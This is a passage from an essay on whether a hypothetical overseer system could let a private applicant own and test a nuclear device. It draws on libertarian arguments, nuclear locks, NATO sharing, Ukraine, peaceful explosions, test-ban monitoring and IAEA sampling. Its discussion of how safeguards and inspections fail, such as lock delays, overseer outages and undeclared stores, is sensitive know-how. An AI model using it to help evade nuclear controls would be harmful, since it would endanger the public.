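In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that a theory of rights can't forbid every action that might harm somebody, because almost any action might, and he finds no obvious probability at which to draw the line. Elsewhere in the book he tentatively suggests that nobody may forbid an act that would be harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step toward that wrong. This principle is the best one for the applicant, who has made no such decision and intends none. However, it covers only one of the four ways misuse can happen, because a thief, a kidnapper or a fire can cause the disaster without any further decision of hers.

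Nozick also thought that people forbidden to take a risk may deserve compensation if the activity is common and important in people's lives, as when the law bars an epileptic from driving. He reasoned similarly about the state. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that people who enforce their own rights put their neighbours at risk of open conflict, or at least in fear of it, so a dominant protection agency may forbid this but must compensate those it stops. An overseer with a monopoly on firing is in much the same position, but it would probably owe the applicant very little, since keeping nuclear weapons has never been an ordinary part of anyone's life.

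Walter and Matthew Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, hold that the only wrong is using or threatening force against people or their property, so merely owning a rifle is innocent. Their test for any weapon is whether its owner could in principle confine the harm to aggressors. A bazooka passes even if someone aims it badly, but a hydrogen bomb in a city fails, so its owner may not keep it.

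Under the Blocks' test, the more crowded a place is, the weaker the weapons a person may own there. They would allow hydrogen bombs in space, where somebody might need one against a meteor, and atom bombs in basements on Jupiter if the planet had 1,000 evenly spaced inhabitants. In a world as packed as a crowded phone booth, they would ban even pistols. A footnote adds that if somebody could detonate a very small nuclear weapon in a desert or underground without violating anyone's rights, there would be no libertarian ground for banning its possession there, which helps the applicant considerably.

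They also consider a collector who wants a hydrogen bomb in his city basement only to contemplate it. They would let him have the shell casing but not a live bomb, even if he says that only a live one gives him the proper artistic jolt. His peaceful intentions don't settle the matter, because what counts is how a reasonable neighbour would see the bomb. They compare him to an actor with a rubber knife who runs at a stranger shouting "Kill!", and argue that a stranger who shot the actor would be acting in self-defence.

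Fegley and Dominiak, in *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), reply that this leaves out property in land and gives too much weight to what third parties claim to feel. They add that possession can't violate anyone's rights because it is a status and not an act, and that acquiring a nuclear weapon isn't an imminent attack that would justify force in self-defence. Their *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025) restates these points and adds the example of a man who settles with his bomb on an empty planet. If others later knowingly build houses within the blast radius, they argue, the newcomers would have little ground to demand that he disarm. Walter Block's answer on possession, which they quote, is that danger is enough, since a man may not swing his arms if he might hit somebody's nose.

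Block's argument is the stronger one for bombs. Waiting until an attack is imminent makes sense if the victim still has time to respond, as she does when a man reaches for a knife. With a live nuclear device, she may have no time. The danger to the neighbours then depends on what would stop the owner from detonating it, and governments have several decades of experience with such safeguards.

### Warheads with somebody else's lock

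In December 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a young American sentry and his rifle to keep them under American control. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These are locks inside nuclear weapons that keep them from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

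The engineers needed a lock that would hold only until troops could recover or destroy the weapon. No thief is publicly known to have tried to break one, so the public evidence for how long one would hold is mostly its designers' confidence. Owners can also weaken their own locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Strategic Air Command had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

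The two-person rule, which doesn't depend on codes, requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anybody handles a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice a wrong step by the other. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. Skill and time hardly help someone get around the rule, but it fails as soon as the second person agrees, gives in or stops paying attention. In August 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. An applicant living alone on a ranch has no second person, so the overseer would have to fill that role.

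Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, possession and control belong to different governments. Independent analysts estimate that the United States keeps about a hundred bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Allied pilots train to drop them, but American troops guard them and the United States keeps the codes, so it argues that the arrangement respects the treaty ban on transferring control. The hosts have never tried to take the bombs, but they are allies and American soldiers are present, so this record is little evidence that the arrangement would work with a hostile host. The closest it came to a scare was in July 2016, when Turkish authorities responded to a failed coup by arresting the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base and cutting off the base's outside power for about a week. The bombs were locked and stored in underground vaults, and the Americans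 had time to wait.

Ukraine is a much closer match for the applicant. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with a greater number of smaller tactical ones, which Russia had removed by May 1992. Ukraine soon took over the bases and the troops, but the launch codes stayed in Moscow. In July 1993 Ukraine's parliament declared that the country owned the weapons.

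Of the elements of ownership on Honoré's list, Ukraine had possession and claimed the capital, but it couldn't use the weapons. The claim to the capital had value, because under an agreement of January 1994 Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in the Budapest Memorandum, which Russia broke in 2014. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

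The locks held for four and a half years, even though Ukraine had missile factories, experienced engineers and uninterrupted access. But Ukraine is not known to have made a determined attempt to break them, and many analysts at the time thought it could have gained control in several months to a couple of years. The warheads also needed regular servicing, and Ukraine had no plant that could do it. A lock therefore delays a capable holder, and its value depends on how the delay is used.

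### The intervention margin

The overseer's version of this question is whether it would have time to step in. The intervention margin is the time between the first reliable sign of misuse and irreversible harm, minus the time the overseer needs to act:

margin = (time of harm − time of first reliable sign) − time needed to act

The overseer can prevent the harm if the margin is positive, but can only watch or clean up if it is negative. The examples below use invented figures, except for the flight time, which is roughly that of an intercontinental missile.

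| Weapon | First reliable sign | From the sign to irreversible harm | Time needed to act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked bomb | An alarm reports tampering | 30 days to defeat the lock | 2 days for a team to arrive | +28 days |
| Armed missile | A satellite sees the launch | 30 minutes of flight | 2 days to evacuate the target city | About −2 days |
| Contagious pathogen | Doctors recognise the disease on day 21 | −1 day, because the outbreak outgrew control on day 20 | 7 days to trace and isolate the infected | −8 days |

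The missile's margin would improve if the overseer could shoot it down, but no defence reliably stops a serious attack. The overseer could also be built into the firing circuit and refuse the launch command, but the missile would then be locked and no longer armed in the relevant sense.

For the pathogen, suppose a release infects ten people, the number doubles every three days, and health officials can trace and isolate at most a thousand. The outbreak passes a thousand on about day 20. If doctors identified it on day 10 instead of day 21, the margin would be +3 days, so better detection can change the result. Janet Parker, a medical photographer and the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in 1978 at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory kept the virus. Doctors took 13 days from her first symptoms to recognise the disease. Officials then vaccinated and isolated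 her contacts, and only her mother also fell ill. They had a vaccine, and smallpox spreads fairly slowly, but an owner who wanted to do harm could choose a pathogen that spreads faster or has no vaccine.

The word "reliable" in the definition also matters, because an overseer can lengthen any margin by acting on weaker signs, such as an odd purchase or an angry message, but it will then act against many more harmless people. If the bomb is locked, the overseer has time to check, and a false alarm only means that an inspector visits the owner, but if the bomb is armed, the overseer may have to use force on a suspicion.

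### Weapons that copy themselves

A lock on a container does nothing about microbes that have already been taken out, and the theft can be hard to notice. An inspector can see if the applicant's nuclear device is missing. But a thief can take a tiny sample of a culture, grow more elsewhere, and leave the original in its locked freezer with the seal apparently intact. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the flask that the spores came from stayed in the institute's collection throughout.

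The owner is the harder case, because anyone with enough access to enjoy owning a culture also has enough to copy it. A single copy outside the lock makes the lock permanently useless.

Information is even harder to control, because anyone who reads it can keep a copy. Film studios encrypted the films on DVDs, but every player had to contain the means of decrypting them, and in 1999 programmers worked out how and published a program that did the same. Nobody could recall it. Similarly, an overseer could encrypt a weapon's design and let the applicant own the file, but if she can ever read it, she can remember it, photograph it or pass it on. If she can never read it, the file is useless to her. So designs, like cultures, need limits on possession.

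### Stopping the shot or keeping back a part

For a device that can't copy itself, the overseer still has to choose when to intervene. It could let the applicant keep a complete, working bomb and block the firing at the last moment, as the Sysop seems to do with the laser. Or it could withhold a component from the start.

The first policy leaves her with more of her property. It works for Yudkowsky's Sysop because every command passes through the Sysop, so the sign and the response happen together. An overseer made of cameras, locks and robots has outages. One that worked 99.99% of the time would still be off for about 53 minutes a year, and a working bomb can be set off in a moment. If the same system guarded 10,000 owners, all of them could fire during those minutes, and an attacker might find a way to cause an outage.

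If the weapon is missing a component, an outage of the overseer does no immediate harm. Suppose the applicant would need a year to make or obtain the part. If the overseer fails for a week, the bomb still doesn't work, and when the overseer comes back it still has nearly a year to intervene. The kidnapper holding her son gains nothing either, because she can't hand over a part she has never had.

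The United States once worked this way. From January 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of the whole stockpile. In mid-1950 the military began to receive the bulky non-nuclear parts of bombs, while the commission at first kept the nuclear cores. This separation ended during the 1950s as the armed forces pressed for weapons they could use at short notice and new designs had the core sealed inside. A government that expects a surprise attack has a reason to give up this safeguard for speed, but the applicant wants to set off one device in a desert on a date she chooses, so she can wait for the part to arrive.

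Which part of the weapon the overseer withholds matters more than how far away the overseer keeps it. The Blocks end their paper with a bomb whose trigger is a mile away. They ask whether the law should allow it, and then whether it should allow 100 yards, ten feet or a millimetre. They find no real solution beyond the judgement of a reasonable man, since a determined evildoer can easily cover a mile. The problem is more tractable if the gap is measured by how long the owner would need to complete the weapon. If the owner could replace the missing trigger in a week, a mile and a thousand miles offer about the same protection. Withholding the plutonium or highly enriched uranium offers more, because making either has taken whole countries years and is difficult to hide.

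So the overseer should keep the core. The applicant would have something close to the shell casing that the Blocks allow their collector, plus a claim on a core, which she could obtain on the day of a test with the overseer's consent. This gives her less than she asked for. It also leaves every core with the overseer, which is reassuring only if the overseer is trustworthy.

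## Testing a weapon under supervision

On the day of a test, the overseer has to bring the core it had withheld to keep the applicant's device harmless. The device is then a complete bomb, and for some hours the safety of the applicant's neighbours depends on how well the overseer runs the test. Whether the overseer should agree to a test depends partly on what the applicant wants from the explosion.

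### Reasons to test

Governments have mostly tested nuclear weapons to learn whether a design works. A United Nations paper counts some 2,000 test explosions up to May 1998, including 1,032 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Some tests were also displays of power. In October 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, equal to 50 million tonnes of TNT, which was bigger than anything it had a military use for. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tonnes. Engineers have also wanted nuclear explosions for digging and mining. If the applicant is telling the truth, she wants a test only out of curiosity.

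Someone who is curious to see a bomb go off, or an engineer who wants to blast out a reservoir, doesn't need to know anything about the device, so the overseer could supply it, fire it and keep the records. A designer wants information that would make her next bomb easier to build, and someone who wants to show her power needs other people to believe she could set off another bomb elsewhere. The overseer would have to refuse both, because a successful test would leave them more dangerous than before.

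The overseer can't reliably judge people's motives, but it may not have to. If it only ever sets off standard devices and shares no measurements, a weapons designer gains very little by posing as a curious collector. Governments made a similar promise in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to give states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Article V and the peaceful explosions

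In 1957 the United States started Project Plowshare, a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union called it a cover for weapons testing, then started a much larger programme of its own. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 Soviet explosions between 1965 and 1988, against 12 American field experiments. More than half of the Soviet explosions either made underground caverns for storing gas products or sent vibrations through the Earth's crust so that geologists could map it. Five were used against fires at gas wells.

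Other countries also wanted the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, promised countries without nuclear weapons these potential benefits, under international observation and through an international body, at a price that excluded research costs. The treaty also forbade the nuclear powers to hand over the devices or control of them, so a country could have had a hole excavated without ever possessing the bomb. An overseer could offer the applicant a similar arrangement. But governments never set up the international body, and no country ever obtained an explosion this way.

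India, which had not joined the treaty, set off its own device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. The U.S. Department of State, in *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes*, saw "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon. An inspector therefore can't establish that an explosion is peaceful by examining the device, and has to rely on the site, the size of the explosion and what people do with the result.

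The United States and the Soviet Union tried to write rules on that basis. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), usually called the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, limited each explosion to 150 kilotons and each group, fired within seconds of one another, to 1,500 kilotons in total. The accompanying *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* laid down the checks:

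1. At least 90 days before putting the explosive into its hole, or 180 days for anything above 100 kilotons, the host had to report the purpose, place, planned date, yield and type of rock.
2. Above 50 kilotons, the host also had to give the number of explosives and the depth and yield of each one.
3. If the total was above 150 kilotons, foreign observers had the right to examine rock samples, to watch the crew lower the explosives and fill the holes, and to keep the entrances in view until everybody left. Between 100 and 150 kilotons they could come if both sides thought it necessary.
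4. Two days before the explosion, the host had to give the planned time to the second.
5. Above 150 kilotons, the observers could measure the yield of each explosion with their own instruments.
6. Within 90 days afterwards the host had to report the actual time and yield, and for a year the other side could ask for explanations.

American officials explained, in a document the U.S. Department of State later published, that observers had more rights at higher yields because a large group of explosions gave a cheat more opportunity to hide an extra one.

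The visitors had to send two identical sealed sets of instruments. The host chose one for the explosion and could keep the other for up to 30 days, so visitors who had hidden a spying device in their equipment had an even chance of handing it over for examination. Two recorders ran side by side during the explosion, and a random draw decided which one the visitors took home. Neither side had to trust the other's equipment, and an overseer's neighbours could use the same procedure to check the overseer's measurements.

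The observers could not look inside the canister, read design papers or go near the firing equipment, and the host alone controlled the explosion. Under a revised protocol, the host could go ahead even if the observers' instruments broke down. A neighbour watching the applicant's test would want the explosion to wait until the independent instruments were working.

President Ford called the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions the first to provide for extensive on-site inspection when he signed it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. But it entered into force only in December 1990, after the American programme had ended in 1977 and the Soviet one in 1989, so no observer ever attended a peaceful explosion under it. Most of the Soviet explosions were between 2 and 20 kilotons, far too small to require observers. The best evidence that such supervision can work comes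 from weapons tests. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams each measured one of the other side's tests, in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

### Why governments gave up peaceful explosions

Plowshare's engineers successfully used nuclear explosions to release natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive. Expected doses to the public were less than 1% of natural background radiation. Nordyke writes that by the early 1970s Americans would accept hardly any product containing radioactivity, and that the gas companies would have had to treat hundreds of wells over decades to make money. The Soviet programme stopped because Mikhail Gorbachev included peaceful explosions when he suspended weapons tests.

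Nobody ever settled what some of the explosions were for, either. The Soviet Union said that three large ones near the Caspian Sea in 1969 and 1970 were experiments in making reservoirs, but no one is reported to have tried to store water in the craters. Unconfirmed newspaper reports later claimed that the real purpose was to look for a new site for testing megaton weapons. Nordyke thought this claim was consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

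The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China held out longest for an exception and settled for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider the matter, though any one state can block a change. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to read Article V "in the light of" the test ban, according to the conference document in MCIS and CNS's *Materials from the 2000 NPT Review Conference* (2010). In practice, Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions no longer applies.

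### When a willing tester gets it wrong

Even an honest applicant could make a dangerous mistake in the physics. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because an ingredient of the fuel reacted when they had assumed it would not. These designers were among the best scientists in the world and had strong reasons to get it right.

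Blast damage reaches a distance that grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so an explosion 2.5 times too powerful reaches only about 36% further. A generous safety zone can cover the extra distance. Fallout was the greater danger because it went wherever the wind carried it. It reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap about five hours after the explosion, and the Americans took about 50 hours to evacuate the islanders, so the intervention margin was about minus 45 hours. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of its 23 crew died that September. Nielsen says the total number of deaths is disputed.

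He adds that physicists investigated in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Before a test, an overseer would have to tell whether the calculations were sound, like these, or mistaken, like Bravo's. It could insist on designs that people have already tested many times, which removes most of the uncertainty about a standard device, but a new kind of ultraweapon would have no such record.

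Even remote deserts tend to have people living downwind. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, exposed families who got no warning before or afterwards, and one of their descendants, Tina Cordova, told the UN General Assembly that five generations of her family have had cancer (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). One family's history can't establish the cause, but in 2020 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the test had probably caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico.

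Protests about such effects led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state where they happen. *30 years later* (2026), from the doctors' organisation IPPNW, recounts that the nuclear powers went on testing underground. Under the treaty, the applicant's device would have to go down a deep hole. She would feel the ground shake and might see a crater form, but she would not see a fireball or a mushroom cloud, which may be most of what she was curious about.

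An underground nuclear explosion can still release radioactive gas. For Plowshare's first field experiment, Gnome, in December 1961, engineers placed a device of about three kilotons more than 360 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. The United States had invited observers from every UN member. Shortly after the explosion, the material plugging the tunnel leaked, and radioactive gas escaped in front of the observers. The scientific results were good, but Nordyke calls the publicity a disaster.

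The Soviet Union's Chagan explosion of January 1965 created a crater for a reservoir, as intended, but released about 20% of its radioactive products into the air. Its 140-kiloton yield would have been within the limit of the later Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. The treaty's protocol also set a minimum depth in metres of 30 times the yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4. For Chagan that is about 128 metres, and the device was 178 metres down, so it would have met this requirement too. Only the general duty to obey the 1963 test ban would have ruled it out, and engineers could have judged that in advance only by predicting the leak.

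### What the monitoring network detects

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect explosions. About nine-tenths of the 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories planned for the network are working.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
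| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at half of them, radioactive gas |

Seismic stations locate an event and estimate its size within hours. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, while an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the two produce different patterns of waves. A large chemical explosion can produce waves much like those of a small nuclear one, but radioactive dust or gas shows that an explosion was nuclear.

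The network's designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. The organisation now puts the threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was smaller than a kiloton, and more than 20 stations in the half-built network detected it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with the test. After the second test, in 2009, no station found any radioactive trace, although the seismic signal was clear.

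The network detected all six North Korean tests. On its own, that is weak evidence of reliability, because six out of six is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 61%, and because North Korea announced its tests. But the stations also record tens of thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts a year, which gives the organisation a much better idea of what they can and can't detect.

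None of this would prevent a test, because the signal arrives after the bomb has gone off, but it would help in checking the overseer. If the overseer announced a one-kiloton explosion at a given place and time, governments and universities could compare the announcement with their own records. The comparison would expose a large lie, but it would be rough, since published estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 test ranged from about 100 to 250 kilotons.

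Small explosions are harder to judge. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, and that the data couldn't establish their cause. IPPNW wrote in September 2026 that all signatories were complying with the treaty, but below the threshold the network alone can't verify either claim. Once the treaty enters into force, inspectors could search a suspicious area, which might settle such cases.

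### The test ban in late 2026

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. By the end of August 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*).

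In the meantime, governments rely on voluntary pauses in testing. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past thirty years, six of them by North Korea, which last tested in 2017. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia said it would resume only if the United States did so first. By September 2026 neither the United States nor Russia was publicly known to have resumed testing, and UN officials were still warning that one test would lead to others.

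A ban on testing slows the designers of nuclear weapons down and leaves them less sure of their weapons, but it doesn't make weapons impossible. The United States dropped a bomb of an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs without a known test. The treaty organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told reporters that any state developing a nuclear weapon would have to test it and that everybody would know, which is true of most programmes.

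Even if the applicant's private test explosion were perfectly safe, other governments might cite it as the end of the pause in testing.

### Simulation, a stand-in and a site in space

Since 1992 the United States has maintained its warheads without exploding any. Its laboratories use computer simulations, small experiments that produce no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and the records of more than a thousand past tests. Their confidence depends heavily on those records, because a simulation can be wrong if its physics is incomplete, as the calculations for Bravo were. A wholly new weapon would have no past tests to compare with.

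A simulation of an explosion's effects, seen from a safe distance, doesn't show anyone how to build the device. Since 2012, the historian Alex Wellerstein has run a public website where anyone can simulate a bomb's effects on any city. But an accurate simulation of the inside of the device teaches the designer much of what a test would, and she can run it repeatedly and share it. Replacing a test with this kind of simulation is safer and less alarming to other countries, which won't mistake it for an attack, but it doesn't keep the knowledge from spreading. The overseer could freely offer simulations of the effects but would have to withhold simulations of the device itself. A collector who wants a real explosion would probably find the effects simulation a poor substitute.

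The overseer could instead carry out the explosion itself, as the nuclear powers were supposed to under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would use a proven design, bury it deep and let the applicant watch from several kilometres away. She could press a button, but it would only send the overseer a request to detonate. She would learn only that a standard bomb works, which has been public knowledge since 1945, and its yield, which foreign seismologists would publish anyway.

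Supervised testing works only if the tester didn't supply the design. If she did, she would learn from the explosion alone that her design was sound, which is what she most needed to know, and no later rule could make her forget it. Withholding the instrument readings would hardly help, since she could get a rough yield from the news.

Other countries are unlikely to mistake a buried explosion for a missile attack, but they may well think it is a weapons test. After the Chagan explosion, the United States detected radioactivity over Japan, suspected that a large weapons test had leaked by accident and demanded an explanation. The Soviet Union replied that the amount was insignificant, and after further exchanges both governments let the matter drop. Advance notice, like that required by the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, would reduce the suspicion. But it would reassure people only as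 far as they believed the overseer, so they would also need their own instruments at the site and some assurance that the overseer wasn't using one explosion to hide another.

The 1963 treaty forbids nuclear tests in space, despite the appeal of a site with no neighbours. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, lists it among the three treaties that then limited American tests. There were good reasons to include space. In July 1962 an American bomb of 1.4 megatons, set off 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind disabled several satellites. An explosion far beyond the Moon would avoid these effects, but the rocket carrying the device could fail at launch. Later in July 1962, a rocket carrying another American test device caught fire on its launch pad at Johnston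 Island, and the destruction of the warhead scattered plutonium over the site.

A rocket is also much easier to mistake for an attack than a hole in the ground. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket, launched to study the northern lights, and thought it might be an American missile. Officers brought President Yeltsin the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. A distant site also doesn't reduce what the tester learns, because her instruments can send the results home. Of the three substitutes, space is the worst option on both problems.

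An overseer could satisfy someone who is only curious by announcing an underground explosion of a standard device and setting it off itself. It is less clear whether the overseer should, because the person would gain little and another government could easily use the explosion as an excuse.

### Why a contagious agent has no safe test

A tester can choose where a nuclear explosion happens and, within limits, how large it is. The explosion is also over almost at once. This was true even of Bravo, which released two and a half times the expected energy. The most important property of a contagious weapon is how well it spreads from person to person in ordinary life. Measuring that directly would require letting it spread, so a successful test would cause an outbreak, and a pathogen that spread better than its maker expected would keep spreading.

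Small experiments can answer limited questions. In 2021 British researchers deliberately infected young, healthy volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19, which was already circulating, and kept them in quarantine. They learned how infection develops in a person, but not how the virus would spread through a city. No doctor could ethically run such a trial with a new and deadly agent, because the overseer would be infecting people to find out how many the agent might kill.

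Animal tests are a poor guide to how a pathogen spreads among humans, and their results can be dangerous in themselves. In 2011 two research groups reported that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. They did this to prepare for a pandemic, but their methods could also help someone cause one, so the dispute over whether to publish them lasted months.

Simulating a contagious weapon instead of testing it has the same problem, because a model accurate enough to replace the test would also help people design such a weapon. Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of biology can be used for good or harm, since someone who can make a virus safer by controlling how it spreads can usually also make it more dangerous.

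A remote site contains a biological weapon less reliably than a bomb, because people and animals can carry infection away. The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1971 a young scientist returned to the port of Aralsk with smallpox after her research ship sailed near the island. Ten people fell ill and three died before officials closed off the city and vaccinated almost everybody in it. A former Soviet general later blamed an open-air test on the island, which would mean that one passing ship was enough to bring the disease out, but other specialists think she may have caught it ashore.

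## Finding weapons nobody has declared

The applicant has told the overseer everything, so it knows where her ranch is. It also holds the core of her device and can inspect her whenever it likes. Somebody who wanted a nuclear weapon to hurt people would have good reason not to apply. An overseer that gave permits to honest owners would therefore also have to find the weapons of people who never applied.

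An undeclared item is a weapon, material or site that its holder hasn't reported to inspectors. Declared items are easier to check because inspectors can compare a list with the store's contents. If the list has 1,000 drums and the store has 990, ten are missing. Undeclared items aren't on any list, so inspectors have to search without knowing where to look or whether there is anything to find.

Finding a hidden weapon proves that somebody lied, but a search that finds nothing only makes a hidden weapon less likely. Suppose the applicant's neighbours think there is a 10% chance that someone in the region has a hidden bomb, and that a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. A second, independent search that finds nothing would bring it down to just under 3%. Further searches would never bring it to zero, and in practice nobody knows whether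 a search finds hidden bombs half the time or one time in twenty.

### How inspectors check a declared stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has the most experience of this kind of checking. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to let its inspectors confirm that they aren't using civil nuclear material for bombs. The agency calls these checks safeguards. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines the terms, and the process goes roughly like this:

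1. The country declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts, much as a bank does. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, gives the amount that should be there. The plant then measures what is there, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for".
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, so that they can tell whether anybody has opened or moved something since their last visit.
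4. On each visit, inspectors compare the accounts with the country's reports, check the seals, and measure a random sample of the items themselves.
5. Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each country.

If a store holds separate, numbered items, the material unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Plants that process powders and liquids always have some, because no measurement is perfect. The agency expects an error of about 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, so a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year could be off by 80 kg without any theft. Inspectors there therefore also rely on cameras and more frequent checks. An overseer that kept finished cores would have an easier task, because it would only have to count them.

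The agency also has to decide how large a loss matters and how quickly it must find one. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. The conversion time is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else. The last column of the table gives the detection goals the agency used for decades.

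| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for finding a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time it takes to detect a loss should roughly match the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. For metal, detection can take longer than conversion. If a thief took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, the parts could be ready about 20 days before the inspectors noticed. That could easily be too late to intervene, though assembling and delivering a bomb would take more time. For low-enriched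 uranium, a yearly check roughly matches the longest conversion time.

### How many items to check

Measuring every item in a large store would take too long, so inspectors check a sample. The agency's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that would have to be missing for the loss to matter, and β is the chance of missing the violation that the inspectors are willing to accept.

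If inspectors check n of N items, each missing item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d missing items are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a store has 1,000 drums with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would need ten drums to get a significant quantity, so d is 10. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the theft, they have to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or about 206 drums. The agency also uses detection probabilities of 50% and 20%, which would require checking 67 and 23 drums. These figures assume that an inspector who measures an empty drum always notices.

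It is much harder to detect one missing item than ten. Suppose the overseer holds 1,000 cores, and the applicant's neighbours want to be sure that it hasn't lost or given away even one. Now d is 1, and they would have to check 900 cores for a 90% chance of detecting that one is gone, so they might as well check all of them.

In every case, N counts only the items on the list. Inspectors who measured all 1,000 drums would be certain that nobody had taken any, but would learn nothing about a second store in another town. A government that wanted to cheat and knew how good the inspectors were at the first store would have a reason to use the second.

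### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order each time. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept inspections anywhere, and the inspectors discovered a secret programme, with thousands of staff, to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had had no right to enter.

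The leads came mostly from outside the safeguards system. An Iraqi defector described the enrichment equipment, and intelligence agencies supplied satellite images. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

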